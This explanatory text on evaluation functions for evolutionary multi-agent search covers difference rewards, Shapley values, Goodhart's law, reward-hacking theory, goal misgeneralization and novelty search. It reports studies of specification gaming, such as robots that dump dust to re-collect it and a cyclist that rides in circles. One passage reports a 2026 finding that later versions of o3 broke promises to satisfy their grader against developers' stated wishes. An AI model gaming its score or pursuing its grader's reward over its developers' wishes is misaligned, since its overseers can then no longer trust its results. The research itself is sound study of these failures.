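The published rover formula removes only the rover itself. Each rover's network takes the distances to other rovers as input, so one rover's early moves can change where the others go later. The formula is therefore exactly factored for a rover's position at a single time step, but only approximately factored for its behaviour over a whole test.

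A designer with a simulator could rerun the test without agent i, which would make the subtracted term independent of that agent again. With 30 rovers, this would take up to 30 extra runs per test. Calculating D from the record requires no reruns and no model of how the system would have developed, which Wolpert and Tumer consider a major advantage.

### Comparing candidates that had different teammates

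Factoredness concerns two states in which all other agents behave identically. Evolutionary search often compares controllers that were tested with different teammates.

In Agogino and Tumer's method, each rover keeps a population of ten neural networks. It picks one for the next test, usually the highest scorer, and mutates it. After the test, the rover returns the network to the population with its new score and deletes the lowest scorer. The other rovers are changing their networks too, so the ten scores come from tests with different teams.

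The table above shows how this can mislead selection, even though both D and G are factored. If B's worse position is tested while A is far away and its better position while A is near, D is 5.75 for the worse position and 3.6 for the better one, so the worse controller ranks higher. If A's positions are swapped, the worse controller ranks higher under G, with 12 for the worse position and 9 for the better one.

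For this reason, Colby and Tumer (2012) call credit in many such methods "subjective and context dependent". They combined D with a "hall of fame", a stored approximation of the best collaborators, to guide the search. Designers can also test each controller in several teams and average the results, but this takes more computation.

Being factored does not by itself guarantee that D makes agents more likely to select optimal actions. In *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (2015), Colby and Tumer pointed out that nobody had yet derived the conditions under which it does, and they derived some.

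### Teams that get stuck

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own score by changing only its own behaviour. When every score is factored, the Nash equilibria are the states in which no agent can raise G by changing alone. G may still be far from its maximum in these states, because some improvements require several agents to change together.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a game for two agents with two actions each. With his numbers as the values of G, and compass directions as the actions, it looks like this:

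| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| A goes north | 0 | 2 |
| A goes south | 3 | −1 |

If A goes north and B goes south, G is 2. Either agent would lower G by changing direction alone, so the team is stuck, although G would be 3 if both changed.

Simultaneous changes can also lower G. If both agents start in the north, either would raise G by going south alone, but if both go south at once, G falls from 0 to −1. When only one agent changes at a time and every change is an improvement, G keeps rising, so a team with finitely many options must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Evolutionary search usually changes many agents at once, so it lacks this guarantee.

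Garrido-Merchán proves that D has the same equilibria and the same improving moves as G, so D does not remove these traps. D can still change how easily an agent finds an improving move.

For some tasks, there is a limit to how bad an equilibrium can be. *Compensation Design* (2026) traces the central result to Vetta (2002), who studied problems with diminishing returns, where an agent adds less to G the more teammates it has. The rover problem has diminishing returns because a second rover near a site adds little or nothing.

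If adding an agent also never lowers G, every equilibrium under D reaches at least half of the best possible G. We can show this by adding the best possible team to a team at equilibrium. Because of diminishing returns, each newcomer adds at most the D it would have in its counterpart's place. At equilibrium, that is no more than the counterpart's current D. The current D scores add up to at most G, again because of diminishing returns, so adding the newcomers at most doubles G.

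### Tasks that need several agents at once

The argument fails when agents are worth more together than apart. *The Power of Suggestion* (Zerbel and Tumer, 2020) gives the example of a table that takes three agents to lift. An agent that tries to lift it alone is doing the right thing, but G is zero with or without it, so its D is zero too. Selection can't favour the behaviour until three agents happen to try lifting the table at the same time.

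Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, introduced a score for such tasks. Instead of removing the agent, the computer adds n imaginary copies of it and divides the change in G by n:

D++(i, n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] / n

Setting n = −1, which removes the agent, gives D again. The method first compares D with D++ for the largest number of partners the agent could need. If D is at least as high, the method keeps D. Otherwise it adds copies one at a time until the score rises.

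Suppose lifting the table is worth 12 and additional helpers make no difference:

| Agents at the table | G | D | D++ with one copy | D++ with two copies | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A lone agent now gets 6 points for going to the table. Dividing by n makes the score higher when fewer partners are missing. Once all three agents are there, copies add nothing to the score, so the method also needs D.

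The drawback is that the score is no longer factored. Suppose an agent is doing a job worth 4 that it can manage alone. If it leaves for the empty table, its score rises from 4 to 6 while G falls by 4. The move benefits the team only if two more agents follow.

Zerbel and Tumer address a similar problem, in which agents have to surround a target with several sides. An agent can be drawn to a six-sided target even though five others are unlikely to join it. Zerbel and Tumer let a supervisor choose the imaginary partners. For the six-sided target, the supervisor can suggest partners that do nothing, which reduces the additional reward to zero, and for a three-sided target it can suggest useful ones.

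Copies also fail in mixed teams. If a site needs three different types of rover, three copies of the same type earn no reward there. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019) therefore have agents learn which types of imaginary partner tend to produce a reward.

D can also be zero because agents duplicate each other. If two language models would each answer a question correctly alone, removing either one doesn't change the team's result, so both get a D of zero. Adding copies doesn't help, since the team already has more agents than it needs.

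### Comparison with Shapley values

D scores do not generally add up to G. In the rover example before B's move, A's D is 5 and B's is 3.6, a total of 8.6, while G is 14. The remaining 5.4 is value the team would keep if either rover left, so it counts toward neither rover's D.

The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a group's earnings, always gives shares that sum to the total. An agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one by one. D is the amount an agent adds when it joins last.

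Garrido-Merchán compares the two using an example with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 each produce 4 alone, and agent 3 produces 1. Agents 1 and 2 together produce 11, either of them with agent 3 produces 8, and all three produce 14. Across the six possible orders in which the agents can join, agent 1 adds 4 twice, 7 twice and 6 twice, for an average of 5.667.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
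|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5.667 | 5.667 | 2.667 | 14 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 3 | 15 |

Here the D scores add up to more than G, because each agent gets full credit for gains that depend on the others.

*Distributed control and game design* (2019) notes that, of the rules it considers, only the Shapley value divides the total exactly. That would matter if the scores were payments, but selection only has to rank an agent's own controllers. For that purpose, the Shapley value has a more serious defect, which is that it isn't factored.

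With two rovers, B's Shapley value is the average of its P and its D, so it starts at (9 + 3.6)/2 = 6.3. If B moves to squared distances of 11 and 16, the selfish part, P, rises to 11.59, and the part that tracks G, D, falls to 2.1. P rises by more than D falls, so B's Shapley value rises to 6.85 even though G falls from 14 to 12.5.

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (2014) describes in general terms the trade-off between Shapley shares and marginal contributions, which are D with absence as the default. Both rules guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Shapley shares always add up to the total, while marginal contributions guarantee that the best allocation is an equilibrium.

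The Shapley value also takes more computation than D, which needs only one comparison per agent. An exact calculation for one agent covers every group of teammates, which for a team of 30 means 2²⁹, or about 537 million, groups. Researchers usually estimate the value from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team.

### Errors in G carry over to every agent

The theory takes G as given. Wolpert and Tumer call it the "provided" world utility, and none of the theorems depends on whether G expresses what the designer wants. Factoredness aligns the agents with G even if G misstates the designer's goal.

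Suppose a designer evolves a team of 50 of the cleaning robots described at the start, and G is the total dust that enters their bins. A robot that dumps out old dust to sweep it up again raises G while making the floor dirtier, and its D rises by the same amount.

Under G alone, random variation among the other 49 robots might keep selection from acting on that gain for many generations. D removes much of that variation, so the search could find the exploit sooner.

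## Theory: why high-scoring agents can miss the goal

Economists call the problem with selecting on a score Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lehman gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where officials tried to exterminate rats by paying for their tails, and residents began to farm rats.

The law covers several mechanisms, and they need different remedies:

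- The score omits something the designer cares about.
- The score includes luck, and selection favours lucky candidates.
- The agent meets conditions that the tests did not include.
- The agent learns or plans, and what it aims at matched the score only during the tests.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law in a similar way. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists their four variants as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional variant occurs when the search selects agents that scored well by luck, and the adversarial one when an agent seeks out places where the measure differs from the goal.

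### Scores that leave something out

Lehman separates exploits, which raise the score without achieving the goal, from side effects, which do harm while achieving it. The robots that dumped dust and swept it up again were using an exploit, while a robot that breaks a vase as it cleans the floor causes a side effect.

The designer has to measure the goal better to remove the exploit. Preventing side effects also means protecting things unrelated to dust, and Lehman mentions two ways to protect them without listing every possible accident. One is to penalise any change the agent makes to its surroundings, although the designer must then exempt the changes that the task requires. The other is to accept a good enough candidate instead of pushing for the highest score, since side effects may often come from extreme optimisation.

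Side effects are also harder to notice during development, because simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics usually contain only the objects that the task needs. If a robot evolved in an empty room, the fact that it broke nothing there is no evidence that it would avoid breaking a vase elsewhere.

Another classification sorts flawed scores by the designer's mistake. Pan and colleagues (2022), as described in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), distinguish misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A misweighted score includes the right aims but gives them the wrong relative weights. An ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as measuring grams of dust in the bin instead of how clean the floor is. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time, so a robot could score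 well by pushing dust into the corridor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reports that Pan's team built flawed scores by hand for nine settings, and that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

An agent often actively harms an aim that the score omits, because it can take resources from that aim. For example, a robot might have 10 units of power to divide between sweeping, which the designer scores, and steering carefully around furniture, which the designer values equally but does not score. Both have diminishing returns. The score is the square root of the power used for sweeping, and the true value is the score plus the square root of the power used for steering.

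| Stage of the search | Sweeping | Steering | Unused | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 | 3.65 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Late | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the search puts idle power to use, and both the score and the true value rise. Once the idle power runs out, the search can raise the score only by taking power from steering, and the robot ends up worse than it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved that true value can fall without limit when a score covers only some of the relevant features. Their assumptions include diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs.

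This rise and fall may be typical. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers processes in which one parameter sets how strongly a proxy is optimised. Under quite general conditions, as that parameter increases, the true value either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. A designer who can occasionally measure the true value could then stop optimising at its peak. Evolutionary search may not meet these conditions, because a single mutation can introduce a new kind of behaviour after long, steady improvement.

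A flawed score that is harmless with a weak search can therefore become harmful with a stronger one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, conclude that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss. In the formal model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. But for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

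### When one score can safely stand in for another

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer could optimise a proxy with no risk of making things worse. Their theory concerns policies, meaning rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of policy π under the designer's true reward function, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The two functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ such that

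J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, a policy with a higher proxy score is never worse for the designer, and the functions are unhackable.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the designer values each clean room at 1. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the designer prefers two clean rooms to one. The score and the designer's goal are then a hackable pair. If the score counts both the attic and the bedroom, and robots either clean a given room or don't, no robot can outscore another whose result the designer prefers.

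But reversals reappear once robots can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a score of 1 and a true value of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a lower score, 0.5, but a higher true value, 1.5.

The main theorem generalises this. It has four conditions:

- The environment has finitely many situations and actions, and every situation is reachable.
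- Each reward depends only on the current situation and action.
- The set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of that policy's action probabilities.
- Neither reward function gives all the policies in the set the same value.

Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. Unless both functions define the same direction, some small step raises one total and lowers the other, and because the set of policies is open, a small enough step stays inside it. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the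 best, so excluding bad policies doesn't avoid the problem.

Skalse and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies, where every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The proof starts from the true reward function and changes it gradually until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. Designers can't use this method unless they can write down the true reward function.

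In a finite world, evolved controllers that always respond to the same situation with the same action form a finite set, so safe proxies exist for them. The impossibility theorem applies to controllers that choose actions at random with finely adjustable probabilities. Even in a finite set, a particular proxy can fail. The cleaning robots with four switches had only 16 possible designs, but scoring them by grams in the bin still ranked 1111 above 1100, which cleans better. The theorem does not directly cover measures such as an agent's score on its worst trial, because these are not averages of summed rewards.

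The definition is also strict, because even a tiny reversal between two policies that no search would find makes a pair count as hackable. Skalse and colleagues point out that there is little reason to worry if some complex behaviour with a low score would serve the designer well. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if optimising it leads to lower true reward than that policy achieves. A designer can use this definition to ask whether the search will produce something worse than the controller already in use, which is a more practical question than whether any reversal exists.

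### Selection on noise

A score can be right on average and still mislead, because each test includes luck. Write a candidate's score as S = V + E, where V is its true value and E is random error. Assume that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top scorer among 100 candidates is then worth about half its score:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so S has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41.
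2. The largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55.
3. V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's true value averages 3.55 / 2 = 1.77.

Half of the winning score is luck, so a designer who trusts that score expects twice what the agent will deliver. Selection still helped, because a randomly chosen candidate would be worth 0, but the best of the 100 candidates is worth 2.51 on average.

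Averaging n independent tests of each candidate divides the error variance by n. The winner's score becomes 2.51 × √(1 + 1/n), and its true value 2.51 / √(1 + 1/n):

| Tests per candidate | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 16 | 2.58 | 2.43 |

As retesting makes the score more accurate, the winner's score falls while the winning agent improves. This can mislead a designer who compares searches by their top scores. With a total of 400 tests, testing 100 candidates four times each gives a winner with a score of 2.80 and a true value of 2.24. Testing 400 candidates once each gives a winner with a score of 4.20 but a true value of only 2.10.

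Designers can save computation by retesting only the leaders. Retesting only the winner gives a fair estimate of its value but can't change which candidate was chosen. Survivors also need new tests in later generations. If they keep their old scores, a mediocre candidate with one lucky result can hold its place for a long time, because challengers have to beat its inflated score.

With normally distributed errors, harder selection keeps raising the true value, but more slowly than the score. Rare, large errors are more harmful. Suppose one test in a hundred has a glitch that adds 20 points. Among 100 candidates tested once, there is a 63% chance that at least one benefits, and the winner's true value then averages only about 0.2. Retesting exposes the glitch if it occurs at random, but if the agent's behaviour triggers it, it recurs in every retest and is an exploit.

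### Conditions that differ from the tests

Selection can't distinguish between two agents that behave identically in every test, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. Which one the search produces depends on chance and on which kind the method finds more easily. This can happen even if the score is correct.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes failures of skill from failures of aim. In one experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that knew the order and could be copied. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly and collected repeated penalties, even though it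 could observe them. This is a failure of aim. An agent that moved at random would have scored around zero, so the trained agent's skill made its score worse.

Shah and colleagues call the second outcome goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent has the abilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, yet behaves there in a way that fits some other goal. This definition makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent, but applying it requires judging the agent's abilities. Their provisional test is whether a little extra training would be enough for the agent to do the intended task.

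Their other experiments show that the cause can be as ordinary as short training episodes. In a grid world with apples, monsters and protective shields, one agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, even though shields never earned any reward, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on episodes of 100 steps removed the problem.

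In another experiment, the agent's own progress changed the conditions. The agent earned reward for felling trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While it was unskilled, felling more trees was always better. Once it became competent, it cleared the forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to limit its felling.

More varied tests are the obvious remedy, but designers often don't know they need them. Lehman notes that evolutionary robotics experiments sometimes test the finished agent only in the situations in which it evolved. He also suggests borrowing inverse reward design, which treats a score as evidence about the designer's goal only in the kinds of situation the designer had in mind. In other situations, the system could ask a person or switch to a controller known to be safe.

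An inaccurate simulator creates the same problem throughout a run. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the hackability theorem to this case. If the set of policies contains an open set, the simulator and the real world rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or all policies perform equally well in one of the two. For simulators, even a finite set of policies does not in general guarantee that a safe approximation exists.

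The paper does show how to keep such reversals small. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next. No two policies can swap places by more than ε in both worlds if the agent's effective planning horizon, in steps, is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. So a simulator has to be 100 times more accurate to support plans about ten times as long. Many evolved controllers run for hundreds or thousands of steps, so this guarantee will rarely cover a whole test.

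### Agents with goals of their own

When evolved agents learn during their lifetimes, an internal reward determines what each agent learns to do, while the evaluation function determines which agents reproduce. Work in economics and computer science explains why selection often favors an internal reward that differs from the evaluation function.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people want food and sex when only successful descendants count in evolution. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a risky meal. Accepting leads to reproductive success with probability p, and rejecting with probability q. The agent doesn't observe p or q, but forms an estimate δ of p − q from imperfect signals, using one fixed rule for all signals.

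Success gives the agent a utility of 1, and selection can attach an extra utility y to the act of accepting. The agent accepts if y + δ > 0. The best y satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

The agent should be indifferent exactly when the two options are equally good on average. If its estimates are correct when it judges the options equal, the best y is zero, and the agent does best by caring only about success. Otherwise, selection favours liking or disliking the act itself.

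In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it perfectly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is random and worthless. Without a taste for accepting, the agent succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste, y = 1/3, raises the success rate to 52.5%. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time without any such taste.

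The strength of the taste depends on the agent's error in close decisions, not on the average value of the act. The less informative the agent's estimates are, the stronger the taste may need to be. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can suppress for only a few seconds, presumably because they seldom have good evidence that not blinking is wise. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that evolution may also have favored people who overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

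In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto tested a similar idea in software. They defined the optimal internal reward as the one that gives a particular learning agent the highest average fitness over a range of environments. They then searched through thousands of reward functions for agents on a grid of 36 squares.

In one world, food and water lay in corners that varied between environments. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Among 3,240 reward functions, the best one penalised thirst by giving −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every function that outperformed the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. If the penalty was too large, agents spent too much time on water and too little time eating.

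The other world had boxes that could contain food, but in one condition no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with that reward practised opening boxes during those steps, so they already knew how when food appeared.

These are small worlds, and the researchers searched the reward functions exhaustively rather than evolving them. But the results show that a designer who selects learning agents purely by G can end up with agents that value something else. Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe this as an opportunity in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, since designers can benefit from giving limited agents goals different from their own. The risk comes when conditions change. In a world where boxes never contain food, an agent that values opening them will still spend time doing so, at least until further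 selection removes that preference.

An agent can also aim at the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this in OpenAI's o3, a language model trained by reinforcement learning. They took versions from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that its automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

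A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. So the model became more sensitive to the grader during training, both on this task and on average across 14 coding tests. The method does not establish whether the model valued a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

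A reward-seeking agent is hard to catch by testing, because it behaves well whenever it correctly works out what the test rewards. More diverse training, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, may even make reward-seeking more likely to prevail. It does so in the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, because the same reasoning about reward works in every environment, while a specialised habit works in only a few. The shield-collecting agent needed more varied training, but it was too simple to think about its score. Designers of more capable agents may have to weigh the risk of goal misgeneralization against the risk of reward-seeking.

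### Is natural selection a good model?

Humans are the most familiar evolved agents with goals of their own. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about artificial agents from people's motives.

Those who accept the comparison start from inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. People now understand this quantity and could plan to increase it, but few do. Many use contraception, and hardly any men volunteer as sperm donors on a large scale, although they could father hundreds of children with little effort. So even long selection on a simple criterion need not produce agents that care about it.

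Their best argument is that an artificial agent with abstract drives could abruptly change its behaviour as its knowledge grows, even if its goals stay the same. Natural selection shaped human blinking quite directly, but people have to reason about how to act on abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death. When people learned how diseases spread, the same drives their ancestors had led them to eradicate smallpox, which no ancestor could have attempted.

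Critics reply that natural selection has no fixed criterion comparable to an evaluation function. Fitness is a measure of reproductive success, and the traits that raise it keep changing. Dark moths did better than pale ones in sooty English cities, then worse once the air cleared. Bacteria can gain by making a poison, but when all their rivals are immune, they can gain by not making it. A designer who applies the same score in every generation gives agents a much steadier target and can select for the goal itself from the start.

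The critics also see less divergence in people, who they say still follow the motives that selection gave them, in new surroundings. Most people still want children, friends, status and good food. Family size varied with circumstances long before modern contraception, with smaller families among foragers than among farmers. Defenders answer that contraception did make a large difference, because pregnancy was dangerous and demanding, which made older ways of limiting families, such as infanticide, poor substitutes.

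Both sides accept that a motive can have new consequences in a new environment. Much of their disagreement is about whether to expect a drastic change by default, and one species with one history is too little evidence to settle this.

In evolutionary search, the critics' point about a steady target holds when every agent faces the same tests and is scored the same way. It is weaker when agents compete or adapt to changing teammates, because the behaviour that earns a high score then changes from generation to generation, as it did for the moths. A steady target also does not remove the reason Samuelson and Swinkels give for intermediate goals, which is the agent's limited understanding of its world. The o3 results also point to a failure not seen in the human case. Later versions of o3 did what their grader rewarded even against their developers' stated wishes, whereas most people ignore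 the quantity that selection favoured.

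## Theory: what a change of search method leaves intact

A designer who has worked hard on an evaluation function will want to keep it when a better search method appears. In their 2004 rover paper, Agogino and Tumer wrote that new evolutionary methods can replace older ones "without changing the evaluation functions". This makes the design process modular, which is unrelated to modular neural networks, in which separate parts handle separate subtasks.

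Agogino and Tumer did not test the claim. Every rover in the 2004 paper and in the longer journal version used the simple algorithm described earlier. In the journal version, Agogino and Tumer explain that they wanted to isolate the effect of the evaluation function. In both papers they expect, but do not show, better results from more advanced algorithms.

The claim could mean three things:

- The new method runs on the same scores.
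- The new method finds agents that score as well as before, or better.
- The agents it finds still serve the designer's goal.

A search method can use an evaluation function's scores and still perform poorly. For example, drawing candidates at random is possible with any evaluation function, but it would hardly ever produce a good neural network with thousands of weights.

A search method can also find high-scoring agents that don't serve the designer's goal. In the dust-bin example, suppose the old method never flips the fourth switch. It ends with robot 1110, which scores 6 and removes 6 grams of dust. A more thorough method finds 1111, which scores 10 but removes only 3 grams.

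Changing the search method does not affect factoredness, because factoredness is a relation between an agent's score and G. It could, however, remove the advantage of the difference evaluation function D over G. D helps by removing noise from teammates. If a new method changed one rover at a time while the others behaved exactly as before, D and G would differ only by a constant and rank that rover's networks identically.

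### Order and size

Some selection methods use only the order of the scores, while others also use their size. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 100, proportional selection picks the third 97% of the time. Taking logarithms of the scores keeps their order but lowers the third candidate's chance to 87%. Adding 100 to every original score lowers it to about 50%. Under rank selection, each candidate's chance stays the same across all three cases.

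This matters for utility-based scores, to which a designer is free to add any constant. It also matters for the team scores in the rover example. With rover A near the sites, rover B's two positions compare as follows:

| Score | Better position | Worse position | Chance that proportional selection picks the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 14 | 12 | 54% |
| D | 3.6 | 1.6 | 69% |
| Aristocrat utility | +1 | −1 | Undefined, since the scores add up to 0 |

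A tournament between the two positions picks the better one under all three scores. Proportional selection can't run on the third without rescaling, so the claim can fail even in its weakest sense. This problem would not have appeared with Agogino and Tumer's algorithm, which only needs to rank the networks to pick the best and delete the worst.

Evolution strategies differ in the same way. In the natural evolution strategy shown earlier, scores of 5 and 1 moved the centre by 2α. Squaring them to 25 and 1 moves it by 12α. CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its search region, gives candidates fixed weights by rank, so squaring these scores doesn't change its update. *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012) shows that a closely related update with raw scores loses this invariance.

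*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) treats invariance as a design principle. A method that uses only the ranking of candidates behaves identically on f and f³, so a result on one function holds for every function that ranks them the same way. The drawback is that the method ignores how far ahead the best candidate is.

The invariance applies only to the final score. In the delivery example, taking the square root of each robot's mean number of parcels leaves robot A in first place, but taking the square root of each day's parcel count before averaging puts robot B first, whatever the search method.

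### Scores for steps and for whole episodes

The rover functions are sums over time steps, so they suit both evolutionary methods, which need only the total, and reinforcement learning, which works best with a reward at each step. The communication study's score depends mostly on an agent's worst trial and can be computed only after all 20 trials. A reinforcement learner could receive it as one late reward, but would have to work out which of its actions affected the score. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists delayed and coarse rewards among the causes of slow learning.

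Even with a reward at every step, reinforcement learning and evolutionary methods may rank agents differently. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 after ten steps counts as about 3.5, less than an immediate reward of 5. An evolutionary method that adds up the undiscounted rewards ranks an agent that earns the 10 above one that earns the 5.

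Some hybrids use a separate score for each method. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one that evolves teams on a sparse team reward and trains each agent by gradient methods on a local reward. A designer who switches to this hybrid must also write the local rewards, which may not be factored.

### Deceptive scores and novelty search

A deceptive score ranks the best candidates highest but leads the search away from them, whereas a score with an exploit gives its top ranks to candidates that miss the goal. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) illustrates deception with someone who wants to reach the 100th floor. The elevator is faster, but waiting for it brings no immediate progress, and climbing the stairs does.

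Whether a score misleads a search depends partly on the search method. Suppose a candidate has ten switches and scores a point for each one that is on, except that turning all ten off scores 11. A simple method keeps one candidate, flips each switch with probability 1/10, and accepts the result unless the score is lower. It usually soon has every switch on and gets stuck at 10 points. From there it can improve only by flipping all ten switches at once, which has a one in 10 billion chance per attempt. Testing all 1,024 candidates would find the best one far sooner.

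*Frequency Fitness Assignment* (Weise, Wu and colleagues, 2020) changes one step of this simple method. The new method counts how often each score has come up and keeps the candidate whose score is rarer. It uses only whether two scores are equal, so encrypting the scores doesn't affect the search. On the deceptive problem with s switches, the expected number of tests grows as sˢ for the ordinary method, but in the paper's experiments it seemed to grow as s² ln s for the new one. On the plain task of turning all switches on, the new method was slower by a factor of roughly s.

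This method also needs many candidates to share the same score. If each candidate has a different score, the search becomes almost a random walk. A designer with finely graded scores, such as those of the rovers, would first have to group them into bands.

Novelty search ignores the score during selection. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe each agent's behaviour with a list of numbers and favour agents that differ from earlier ones. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive:

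ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ … μₖ are those nearest behaviours.

They tested this on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The ordinary score was higher when a robot finished closer to the goal, and novelty depended on the distance between finishing positions. Each case used the same evolutionary algorithm and settings. Selection on the ordinary score solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39.

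Novelty search used the designer's goal only to stop a run once a robot had reached it. The designer still had to decide which differences in behaviour count, and Lehman and Stanley say that this measure must fit the task. When they used the ordinary score as the description of behaviour, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. When they removed two outer walls, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the ordinary score. So a designer who adopts novelty search can keep the same statement of the goal and still need a new evaluation.

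Two search methods can succeed equally often and still produce different agents. In the easier of Lehman and Stanley's mazes, selection on the ordinary score and selection on novelty both found a solution in all 40 runs, but the networks averaged 67 connections with the ordinary score and 25 with novelty search. Agents that differ this much internally might also behave differently in another maze, which the success counts don't measure.

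Novelty search may also come close to an optimum without refining the result. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019) describes several ways to bring back the ordinary score, such as a weighted sum, Pareto selection, or a novelty phase followed by a phase that uses the score. With a weighted sum, the designer must again choose relative weights, this time for novelty and the goal.

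### Added rewards

Designers can also guide a search by rewarding intermediate progress, a technique called reward shaping. Bahrpeyma recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of added reward avoids this:

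F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

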